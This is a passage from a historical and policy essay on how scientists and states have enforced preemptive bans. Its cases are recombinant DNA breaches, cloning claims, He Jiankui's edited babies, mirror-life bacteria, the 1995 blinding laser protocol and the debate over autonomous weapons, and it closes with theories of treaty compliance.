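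Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He learned of the mistake on 1 March and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, and his group repeated the work with a different plasmid. Most people heard about the breach only that autumn, after a reporter for the journal *Science* asked NIH about it. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that other scientists were already wondering how the group had finished so fast, since a Harvard team was taking much longer with similar experiments. Rivals have the expertise to spot an implausible result and a motive to look for one.

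Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. In July 1980 he tried to treat two women with an inherited blood disease, one in Italy and one in Israel, by giving them cells with added genes. The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) records that he did not have permission from UCLA or NIH, and that he did not tell the Israeli authorities he would use recombinant genes. NIH began asking questions in September, and newspapers reported the story in October. UCLA asked him to step down temporarily as a division chief, according to The Harvard Crimson (1980), and NIH withheld $162,283. He later lost other grants and his chairmanship.

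These penalties hurt Cline because he depended on a university and public money. A doctor in a private clinic abroad would have had less to lose. The penalties also came after the women had received the cells.

### Human cloning after Dolly

Researchers in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They had put adult cell nuclei into 277 eggs and obtained one lamb. President Clinton quickly barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. In 2001 Britain made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The US Congress never passed a ban, because senators disagreed about whether to allow cloned embryos for research. Governments later disagreed about the same issue at the United Nations. The European protocol and the UN declaration of 2005 provided no inspectors, so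 compliance depended on national laws, where they existed, and on doctors and scientists refusing to take part.

On 27 December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that teaches that extraterrestrials created human life, announced the birth of a cloned girl. It claimed more births in the following weeks. A journalist who had planned to arrange DNA tests gave up in January 2003 because the company had not given him access to the family. An inexpensive comparison of the child's DNA with the supposed donor's would have settled the question, so the lack of a test is strong evidence against the claim. Scientists had almost no way to punish Clonaid because it wanted publicity and did not need their grants or journals.

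Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University was far more credible. In 2004 his team reported in *Science* that it had made stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 it reported eleven more cell lines, matched to patients. Hwang was not trying to produce a child, so the work did not violate bans on reproductive cloning, but it suggested he had solved one of the hardest steps in cloning one. The journal's reviewers missed the fraud. A former member of his laboratory tipped off a television programme, and anonymous scientists found duplicated photographs and posted them online. In January 2006 the university concluded that Hwang had no cloned human cell lines, and *Science* retracted both papers.

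The fraud is also evidence that human cloning was difficult. Hwang's team used more than 2,000 human eggs and failed to produce a single confirmed cloned line, so it is very unlikely that Clonaid had produced several cloned babies with much less expertise. Researchers in Oregon finally made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

Cloning a monkey took even longer. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two healthy macaques cloned from fetal cells, after transferring 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. The team also transferred 181 embryos made from adult cells into 42 surrogates, but the two monkeys born soon died. A year later the team's institute reported five monkeys cloned from one young macaque, which took 325 embryos and 65 surrogates.

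That last result works out to 65 embryos and 13 surrogates per birth. If the rate were similar in humans, anyone who wanted one cloned child would have to recruit about 13 women, most of whom would probably not have a baby. A rich client could afford this but would struggle to keep it secret with so many people involved.

Technical difficulty is enough to explain why nobody had produced a confirmed human clone until about 2018. Since then, the danger and the lack of demand have probably mattered more. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and few people want a child who is a genetic twin of one parent. Scientists' disapproval must have helped, because the experts who could have improved the odds of success stayed away from the work, but nobody can measure how much. Nobody can rule out a secret success either, because a cloned child would look like any other and only a comparison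 with the donor would identify the child as a clone.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

Gene editing is a better test of self-policing because it was much easier. By 2015 the editing tool CRISPR was cheap and widely available, and fertility clinics already had the other necessary skills. Some of the scientists who had called for the 1974 pause now urged restraint in editing human embryos and, according to *Trust in Science*, presented Asilomar as the precedent. That year an international summit issued an unenforceable declaration that it would be irresponsible to use heritable edits in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

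He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited the *CCR5* gene in their embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. The medical case was poor. Critics cited in *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* pointed out that doctors could already prevent a father from infecting his child without gene editing. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* values the treatment and allowances he offered the parents at $40,000, and this offer may have affected their judgement of the risks.

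Many people outside China knew something about the project. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, said he had been present when some of the parents gave their consent, though his lawyers denied that he had done human research on the project. He Jiankui told Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, about the pregnancy. Quake had urged him to obtain ethical approval, and Stanford later cleared Quake of misconduct. When Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, heard about the pregnancy, he replied that he disapproved and did not want to be kept informed. Matthew Porteus of Stanford had told He Jiankui in early 2018 that the plan was reckless, and assumed he would drop it.

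None of He Jiankui's confidants made his work public. *Making sense of it all*, an ethical analysis of the case, points out that whistleblowers usually complain inside their own organisation first, often several times, before going to a regulator or the press. Most of the confidants worked elsewhere and had no such channel. It was unclear which Chinese authority they should call, and scientists are used to keeping one another's unpublished work confidential. Some believed a hospital ethics board had approved the trial, but Chinese investigators later found the approval was forged. The analysis argues that earlier disclosure might have prevented the first pregnancy, or at least the later one that produced a third child. It is still unclear how much support He had from companies and institutions, according to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*.

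Antonio Regalado, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review*, found documents about He Jiankui's trial in a Chinese registry and published the story on 25 November 2018. He Jiankui then announced that twin girls had been born, and three days later he defended himself at a second summit, in Hong Kong. He seems to have expected praise as well as criticism, but *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) reports that his own university joined the condemnation and that 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement against him. No journal published his paper on the twins.

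The university dismissed him in January 2019. On 30 December that year a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and two embryologists who had helped him received lesser sentences, according to *Human genome editing*. The court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because China had rules against implanting edited embryos but had not made it a specific crime. A law that did so, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, took effect in 2021.

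The penalty was heavy, but it came after three children had been born with genetic changes they may pass on. It may have discouraged others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he also wanted to create edited babies. The Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and nobody has reported a birth. Because Rebrikov had announced his plan and needed official permission, the government had a chance to stop him.

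### Companies and a longer moratorium

Scientists condemned He Jiankui but did not agree that heritable editing should stay forbidden. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit said the risks were too great for trials, but in the same statement called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. In 2019 a group that included Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, called for a moratorium and suggested that it last five years. In May 2025 professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium.

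A time limit gives researchers a reason to cooperate, as it did in 1974, but the ban could expire just as the technique becomes useful, as the balloon ban did in 1905. Supporters of the ten-year moratorium would answer that they intend this timing, because by then there should be enough evidence to judge whether editing is safe.

Private companies are preparing for that moment. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American start-ups that had considered editing embryos for pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin tests its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. The company says it only does research, supervised by an ethics board. Creating edited babies is illegal in the United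 States, where since 2015 Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering any application for a trial.

Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million. *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article on Bibaleze.si based on British and American press reports, says Preventive has considered working in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says he has no current plan to implant embryos and will publish his safety results, good or bad, before considering a trial.

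These companies are easier to watch than He Jiankui was, because they recruit staff and investors in public. But a founder with private money has less to fear from losing a grant or being rejected by a journal. Founders may also care less what other geneticists think if they find enough support in groups like the one that met in Berkeley in June 2025. Undark reports that about 100 people attended, and that some wanted to edit embryos to make people cleverer and stronger as well as healthier.

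### The delay before exposure

Colleagues have usually exposed a breach within two years. The experiment or treatment was over by then.

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin gene, San Francisco | Early 1977 | Autumn 1977 | Questions from a *Science* reporter |
| Cline's two patients | July 1980 | October 1980 | NIH inquiry, then newspapers |
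| Hwang's first false paper | February 2004 | Late 2005 | Former colleague, television, anonymous scientists |
| He's first pregnancy | Spring 2018 | November 2018 | Reporter, then He himself |

In every case, somebody other than the offender knew or suspected earlier. The table can include only breaches that came out, so it probably overstates how well scientists detect them. Three of these cases involved a result that the researcher wanted to publish or announce, whereas a clinic that sold edited embryos to a few wealthy families would want the families to keep quiet.

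Berg and Rebrikov stopped in time because they had told others about their plans and were open to persuasion or needed permission. Self-policing can therefore stop researchers who ask first, and those who depend on money or materials that others can withhold. Colleagues usually discover what a determined person with his own resources has done only afterwards, if at all. Late exposure may still be useful where the damage is limited to a few people and punishment discourages imitators.

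### Mirror-image bacteria

It would do little against a microbe that could not be contained. Many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known life uses mostly the same set. Its proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape and might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it.

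In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until they studied the dangers. Like Berg, they gave up work that interested them, but this time they proposed no date for resuming it.

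They gave up less than it may seem. They thought the technology was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, estimates ten to 30 years. It is easier to renounce something nobody can yet make, as with the gas shells of 1899. They would also let chemists continue making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. This legal alternative weakens the case for building a whole cell, although mirror bacteria might one day produce such molecules more cheaply.

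The danger is uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. According to KZ24's Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have raised the possibility that the reversed structure that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system could also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Even so, the synthetic biologist John Glass, quoted in Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland adds that preventing it is proving harder than people might expect.

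Near-unanimity among scientists may not be enough to prevent mirror life because, as with hidden bombs in orbit, small chances add up. Suppose each of a hundred laboratories able to build a mirror cell had an independent 1 per cent chance of ignoring the warning. The chance that at least one went ahead would be 63 per cent. The pause of 1974 had to hold for seven months in a small field, but a ban on mirror life would have to last indefinitely while the necessary skills spread.

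Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a 2026 RAND study, which found that some laboratories have already said they aim to build a mirror cell. According to the study, there will probably be few reliable warning signs, and the first successful experiment could also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. If so, exposing and punishing the scientist responsible would come too late to help.

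For this reason, the proposals concentrate on the earlier steps of self-policing. Funders would refuse to pay for work aimed at creating a mirror cell, and suppliers would screen orders for synthetic DNA and unusual mirror-image components. Suppliers can do this without waiting for a colleague to come forward, as He Jiankui's confidants failed to do. But RAND considers the materials available worldwide, so a refusal by American companies would achieve little unless companies in China and elsewhere refused too.

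## 1995–2026: the ban on blinding laser weapons

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids governments to use the weapon or pass it on, but leaves them free to research, build and store it. The proposals on mirror life go further and are meant to stop anyone from building a mirror cell at all. No government has admitted breaking the laser protocol, and nobody has proved a breach. But armies have since bought lasers that dazzle people, and a laser that dazzles from far away can burn the eye at close range.

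### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if they have other combat uses. The ban covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Article 1 also bars states from transferring such weapons to anyone. Article 2 requires armies to take feasible precautions against blinding people with their other lasers, and Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use.

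Delegates argued about the word "specifically". According to Doswald-Beck, the Americans thought it covered a weapon with blinding as one of several functions, the French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The Red Cross persuaded the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, so a blinding weapon is still banned if it has a second function.

Binoculars were a harder case than electronic sensors because a laser aimed at them passes through the lenses and burns the eye behind them instead of damaging a device. Article 3 exempts incidental blindness from lasers "used against optical equipment". Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a loophole that left only the naked eye protected. Doswald-Beck replies that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate and direct, and therefore not incidental. Her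 reading fits the word "incidental" better, but Article 1 mentions only unenhanced vision.

The protocol also defines blindness as sight worse than 20/200, which means being unable to see at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale measures blur, whereas lasers destroy patches of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Some delegations still wanted a number so that they could tell when someone had broken the rule. Because the test uses both eyes, a soldier who loses sight in only one eye probably doesn't count as blind under the protocol.

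### The American reversal

At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring blinding laser weapons illegal. Most governments at the time thought such weapons were science fiction. According to an American legal memorandum from about 1988, reproduced in an ICRC casebook, the failure of Sweden's later proposals was a sign that few countries wanted any restriction. In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose having a protocol at all.

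In May 1995 Human Rights Watch (1995), a campaign group, published the code names of ten American laser weapon programmes. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that the army said could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress asked the defence secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding.

On 31 August the army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first fifty of about 2,500 weapons it planned to buy. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers designed to permanently blind unenhanced vision. Human Rights Watch complained in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) that he seemed to have chosen words that protected every existing American programme, since the army described the rifle laser as a weapon against optical equipment. But the Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser on 5 October.

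The rifle laser is unlikely to have become less useful in those five weeks. The army's lawyers had written in 1994 that a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect it. The Pentagon therefore gave up a weapon the protocol might have allowed, most likely because of political pressure and the approaching conference. Arkin quotes Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

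Some army lawyers tried to narrow the ban soon afterwards. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) describes a November 1995 memorandum which argued that the parties had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996, after two members of Congress wrote to him about it.

By July 1998, when the protocol took effect, the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding laser programmes, according to Human Rights Watch. The group also noticed that some of them seemed to be returning as dazzlers, lasers meant to overwhelm a person's sight temporarily. It asked the new defence secretary, William Cohen, how the Pentagon distinguished a dazzling laser from a blinding one, and how it would prevent soldiers from using dazzlers to blind.

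### China's ZM-87

In the spring of 1995, Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, offered a tripod-mounted laser called the ZM-87 for sale at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco's leaflet said one major use was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, especially anyone aiming through an optical instrument. Few weapons have so closely matched what the ban later prohibited. The leaflet helped the campaign for a ban by showing doubtful governments that the weapon was real and might spread.

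China had expressed no view on a protocol before the conference, but it negotiated constructively and welcomed the result. By 1996 Norinco appeared to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* says the company made 22 and apparently sold several abroad. Any sale before July 1998 would have been lawful under the protocol.

Two later incidents raised suspicions about the ZM-87. In April 1997 a Canadian helicopter was photographing the *Kapitan Man*, a Russian merchant ship suspected of spying, off the coast of Washington State. The pilot and an American naval officer on board felt severe eye pain and apparently suffered lasting damage. Nobody confirmed that the ship carried a laser. In 2003 sensors on two American helicopters near the border between North and South Korea detected what may have been laser light. UPI (2003) reported that intelligence officials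 suspected North Korea had acquired ZM-87s. Neither pilot was hurt, and a military spokesman said such detections happened occasionally along the border. A rangefinder, which measures distance with a laser pulse, might have set off the sensors.

Norinco still makes lasers. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the company has been promoting a 50-kilowatt laser, which one of its managers compared to DragonFire, a weapon Britain has ordered for its warships. In December 2015, China's military press published pictures of soldiers with laser rifles and described the rifles as blinding weapons that could also damage night-vision equipment. Owning such rifles does not violate the protocol, but using them would if they were designed to blind the naked eye permanently, which cannot be determined from pictures.

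### Why a dazzler can also blind

A laser beam spreads slowly as it travels. Suppose it widens by θ metres for every metre of distance. At a distance of L metres it covers a circle θL metres across, and a laser of power P gives an intensity of

I = 4P ÷ (πθ²L²).

This calculation leaves out haze and the width of the beam where it leaves the laser. Drollette (2014), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a green laser that British soldiers used in Afghanistan to dazzle people up to 300 metres away. He says a light that bright can permanently damage an eye at 50 metres. Because intensity falls with the square of the distance L, the beam is (300 ÷ 50)² = 36 times as intense at 50 metres as at 300.

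If S is the highest intensity that an eye can safely bear, the beam is dangerous out to a distance of

D = (2 ÷ θ) × √(P ÷ πS).

Halving the spread of a dazzler's beam doubles its danger distance, and so does quadrupling its power. The LA9, an American dazzler, has a danger distance of 41 metres, and a built-in radar turns the beam off if anybody comes closer. If a soldier could narrow the beam to a third of its normal spread, the danger distance would grow to 123 metres. Drollette notes that some dazzlers have a setting for a narrower beam.

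Binoculars make a laser dangerous from much further away. A common pair that magnifies seven times collects about 49 times as much light as the naked eye, so someone looking through them can receive the same dose from seven times as far away. Doswald-Beck's figures for the battlefield lasers of the 1990s are similar, at up to a kilometre for the naked eye and several kilometres for a person using optics.

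Light with a wavelength between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres reaches the retina, but people can see little of it beyond 780. The rangefinder on the American Abrams tank works at 1,064 nanometres, so it can injure the eyes of a soldier who cannot see the beam. A dazzler has to use visible light, so an army that aimed an invisible laser at people could hardly claim that it meant to dazzle them, although it might say it was attacking their sensors.

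Inspectors would find this ban hard to police. They could measure a laser's power and spread and calculate from how far away it would blind someone, but almost every military laser blinds at some distance. A dazzler is lawful because its designers did not intend it to blind, and inspectors could learn little about that intent from measurements. A doctor can often recognise a laser burn, but usually cannot tell whether it came from a weapon or a rangefinder, or whether anyone meant to cause it.

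### Injuries and accusations

| Case | Reported harm to people | What is known about the laser |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian helicopter, 1997 | Apparently lasting damage to two people | Nobody confirmed that the Russian ship had one |
| American helicopters in Korea, 2003 | None | Sensors may have detected one; type unknown |
| American soldiers in Iraq, 2008–09 | 45 injuries, two of them permanent | American lasers, used by accident |
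| Ukrainian border guards, 2016–18 | Eye injuries in five incidents | Ukraine blames Russian-led forces; device never identified |
| American aircrew in Djibouti, 2018 | Two minor injuries | Washington blamed a Chinese base; China denied it |
| Philippine coast guard crew, 2023 | Temporary blindness | China said its ship used a hand-held speed detector and a green pointer |

The injuries in Iraq are the best documented. American soldiers used dazzlers to warn drivers who came too close to convoys and checkpoints. *Military sees rise in eye injuries from lasers* (Stars and Stripes, 2009) reports that one support command recorded 64 laser incidents after November 2008. According to FindLaw, one soldier permanently injured his eye when his beam bounced off bulletproof glass, and another suffered permanent damage when a convoy passed through a checkpoint. One of the two was left legally blind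 in the injured eye. These were accidents, so they did not breach Article 1. The command confiscated unapproved lasers and improved its training, much as Article 2 requires. By early 2010 units were putting their dazzlers away, partly because of the injuries. Another reason, according to a safety sergeant quoted in *Treat lasers as weapons, experts say* (Vanklompenberg, 2010), was that commanders had found the dazzlers did not work very well.

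Much less is known about injuries to the Iraqis the soldiers aimed at. Stars and Stripes asked officials, hospitals and human rights groups, and none had figures. Military doctors recorded American soldiers' injuries, but an Iraqi driver with a damaged eye might never have connected it with the green light of a dazzler at a checkpoint, so the lack of figures does not show that the dazzlers were safe.

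The Ukrainian cases come closest to a breach. Between July 2016 and October 2018, Ukraine's border service reported five incidents at a checkpoint near Maryinka, in the country's east. All the injured guards had been looking through binoculars or similar instruments, according to Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Russian-controlled militants reportedly use blinding laser weapons against Ukrainian border guards*. In the first incident, men using monoculars were injured in one eye, and the man using binoculars had burns in both. A border service spokesman, quoted in Kyiv Post's *Russia reportedly tests prohibited blinding laser weaponry in Donbas*, thought the beam came from about a kilometre away. The guard hurt in October 2018 lost 80 per cent of the function of his right eye.

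This pattern of injuries is good evidence that intense light came through the instruments, and the doctors attributed the damage to lasers, but the injuries do not identify the device. Most of the guards saw a coloured flash, which is weak evidence against an ordinary rangefinder, since many rangefinders use invisible light. All the evidence comes from one side in a war, and the Ukrainians never found the laser. Even if they had, Russia could have argued that it was an anti-optics weapon and that nobody had aimed it at unenhanced vision. The protocol has no complaint procedure for testing that argument.

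The protocol may also not cover the incidents at sea and in the air, because the negotiators meant it to apply in wars between states and in civil wars. They did not take up an Austrian proposal to cover peacetime too. A coast guard that dazzles a rival crew in disputed waters may endanger lives, but it probably does not violate the protocol, particularly if the crew recover their sight. The Soviet Union and the United States did agree in 1989 to restrain dangerous uses of lasers in peacetime. Soviet ships were involved in four more laser incidents with American aircraft that autumn, before the agreement took effect.

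Many of the newest laser weapons are aimed at machines. In 2022 Russia claimed that its Zadira laser had shot down a Ukrainian drone from five kilometres away, but the Pentagon had no indication that anyone had used laser weapons in Ukraine, DW reported. In February 2025 a Ukrainian commander said that Ukraine's laser was already hitting objects in the air, Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Confirms Use of Secret Laser Weapon on Russian Targets*. The protocol bans neither weapon if its purpose is to destroy drones.

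Rahmi, Danial and Susanti, in *China’s LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV Certain Conventional Weapons Convention* (2026), would apply the ban more widely. They argue that China cannot exempt the LY-1, a powerful laser for use against drones and missiles, merely by calling it an anti-sensor weapon, because permanent blindness is a foreseeable result of using it. Judging a weapon by what it can do as well as by its label is reasonable, but a ban on every laser that could foreseeably cause blindness would also cover many of the rangefinders that Article 3 was written to protect.

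### Why governments gave up blinding lasers

Low military value explains much of why states have observed the ban. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons of this kind without fully fielding one. It sent two types to the 1991 Gulf War but used neither. A laser hits only targets in direct line of sight, and a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. But the Army planned to buy 2,500 rifle lasers, and the Marine Corps had its own requirement for a laser weapon, so some in the military evidently saw a use for them.

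Armies also gave up little under the protocol, because they kept almost every laser they valued. Britain and the United States insisted on protecting rangefinders and the lasers that guide bombs. The delegates at St Petersburg had done something similar in 1868, when they banned small explosive bullets but kept artillery shells. Dazzlers then gave armies a legal way to stop a driver or distract a sniper, so they had less to gain from blinding anyone permanently.

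Fear of facing the same weapon probably mattered more in Washington than elsewhere. American troops relied heavily on optical equipment, and the Marine Corps warned that an enemy laser could permanently blind marines who used binoculars. Experts who met at the Red Cross in 1991 predicted that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. The Red Cross also expected mass-produced blinding lasers to cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The American rifle laser was going to cost at least $85,000, so the weapons may not have spread as quickly as the Red Cross feared. The worry was mainly that other countries would acquire blinding lasers. There is little evidence that any army had one ready but held back for fear that its enemy would retaliate in kind.

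Public revulsion best explains the timing. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch turned a technical subject into a question about blinded soldiers, and groups of doctors and veterans joined them. Early in 1995, before the Pentagon had a policy, the American commander in Somalia refused to let his troops dazzle people with lasers. One objection to the ban, from an essay in the legal journal Just Security, is that medicine is getting better at treating blindness and that bans on particular technologies can become outdated. That might eventually weaken the case for this ban, although nobody could restore a burned retina in 1995.

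Revulsion helped to stop the programme because the weapon was not very valuable. If armies had depended on blinding lasers as they did on rangefinders, a letter from 51 members of Congress would probably not have helped. The ban was also less preemptive than its supporters often claim. Britain had put lasers on its warships in the early 1980s to dazzle pilots, and American military doctors thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war.

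### The argument over autonomous weapons

In November 2015, campaigners presented the laser protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with a Harvard law clinic, points out that governments had raised many of the same concerns about banning blinding lasers. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited these weapons, and many worried that a ban would hold back useful technology. They adopted the protocol anyway, and lasers went on to be used to guide weapons and correct eyesight. The stigma attached to blinding lasers may also have restrained countries that never joined the protocol.

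Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, disagreed later that month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). The paper combines her own study of past bans with one by Sean Watts and lists twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, if armies have not yet adopted it, if the rule is clear and narrow, and if others can identify violations. Blinding lasers met many of the twelve conditions. She thought public campaigning was the only one that clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Such weapons can react faster than people and go where people would die, and some armies already used them. She also expected that it would be hard to tell whether a weapon had acted autonomously.

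The two sides of the debate over autonomous weapons disagreed about whether such weapons already existed. Human Rights Watch meant "fully" autonomous weapons, which it thought were still years away. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) used a broader definition that included existing weapons, and complained that nobody had proposed a coherent definition for the law of war. The laser negotiators had an easier task because they could describe the forbidden weapon in a single sentence.

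Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might. It concluded that this made a ban more urgent, and again cited earlier disarmament treaties as evidence that a ban was achievable and would be effective (Human Rights Watch 2016). Crootof answers that governments are least willing to give up the weapons that matter most, and the early bans Royse describes followed much the same pattern. Crootof's argument is stronger, because showing that the world needs a ban does not show that armies would accept or obey it.

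The laser case does support the campaigners' view that a government's declared position can be a poor guide to what it will eventually sign. The United States opposed any protocol in January 1995 but had accepted one by October. Some of Crootof's conditions also depend on the negotiators. They could make a rule on autonomous weapons clearer and narrower, for instance by banning only machines that target people, although armies might want those machines too.

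Crootof also overstates how well the laser ban has been observed. She says that no signatory has violated it and that no state has used permanently blinding lasers in war. The first Ukrainian accusations came after she wrote, but the suspected injuries in the Iran–Iraq war were already known, and the protocol assigns nobody to look for breaches. This less certain record makes the ban an even weaker precedent, which supports her argument. She still wanted autonomous weapons to be regulated, and proposed a new framework treaty with separate agreements on matters such as accountability and proliferation, because states may accept limits on a weapon that they refuse to ban.

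## 1993–2026: explanations of why states comply without inspection

Crootof drew her twelve conditions from past weapons bans. By then, international relations scholars had spent two decades studying why states keep treaties of any kind, including those on trade and pollution. A high rate of compliance does not settle which explanation is right. According to a review by the political scientist Beth Simmons, even some leading realists, who think that states follow their interests, accept that compliance is fairly widespread.

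### The case for good faith

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, concede that nobody can measure how well states keep their promises overall. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to add these up into a score. They therefore assume that states are willing to comply, an assumption they think is plausible and useful to treaty writers.

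One explanation is that states comply partly because governments have little time, so officials follow an existing rule unless somebody gives them a reason to reopen it. Anyone who proposes an outright violation also has to persuade sceptical colleagues. And because a state can refuse to sign a treaty, or spend years negotiating the text to suit its interests, it has less reason to break the treaties it does sign.

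Chayes and Chayes attribute most failures to comply to unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of them. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help, so punishing them would have achieved little.

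Only part of this applies to preemptive bans. As Chayes and Chayes point out, any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so a lack of capacity rarely explains why a government breaks a weapons ban. Capacity matters more when private people do the forbidden thing, as with cloning. Preemptive bans also start with perfect compliance, which may become harder to maintain as the technology improves, whereas members of a pollution treaty start far from its goal and slowly catch up.

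Unclear rules have caused trouble, from the gas cylinders at Ypres to the Soviet orbital tests of 1967. A government can also use an unclear rule to test what other countries will tolerate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to put the next one, at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

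The Soviet government eventually admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a breach and agreed to remove it. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty over it, because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences. Chayes and Chayes compare this tolerance to the way police treat drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. They judge compliance by whether violations stay within a level that the other parties can accept.

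Sceptics consider this attitude dangerous. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) argues that for a century the United States has repeatedly lost out by expecting its treaty partners to "righteously adhere" to agreements. Russia's record fits neither view well. A 2020 essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences notes that Russia has broken some arms agreements and kept others. It says American verification and the ability to respond in time helped prevent Russia from gaining a clear military advantage from its violations.

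### The selection problem

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties under little enforcement. They argue that this doesn't show enforcement is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect to be broken.

Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. To judge the cuts, she would have to account for the pieces' difficulty.

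Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose two neighbours each plan to own 100 missiles in ten years. A shallow treaty would limit them to 98 each, and a deep one to 40. Suppose also that each missile above the limit is worth 1 unit to a state that cheats, and that cheats are always caught and lose 10 units in trade and goodwill.

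A state that broke the shallow treaty would gain 2 and lose 10, so both states would keep it. A state that broke the demanding treaty would gain 60 and still lose only 10, so both would be tempted to break it. If they foresaw this, they would sign only the shallow one. A scholar who later studied the treaties in force would find one treaty with a mild penalty and no breaches, and might conclude that mild penalties are enough. The demanding treaty would have needed a penalty of more than 60, but it would be missing from the record because the states never signed it.

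Downs and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical trade treaty between two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. A 5 per cent cut holds if the victim answers any breach by raising its own tariffs for two periods, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

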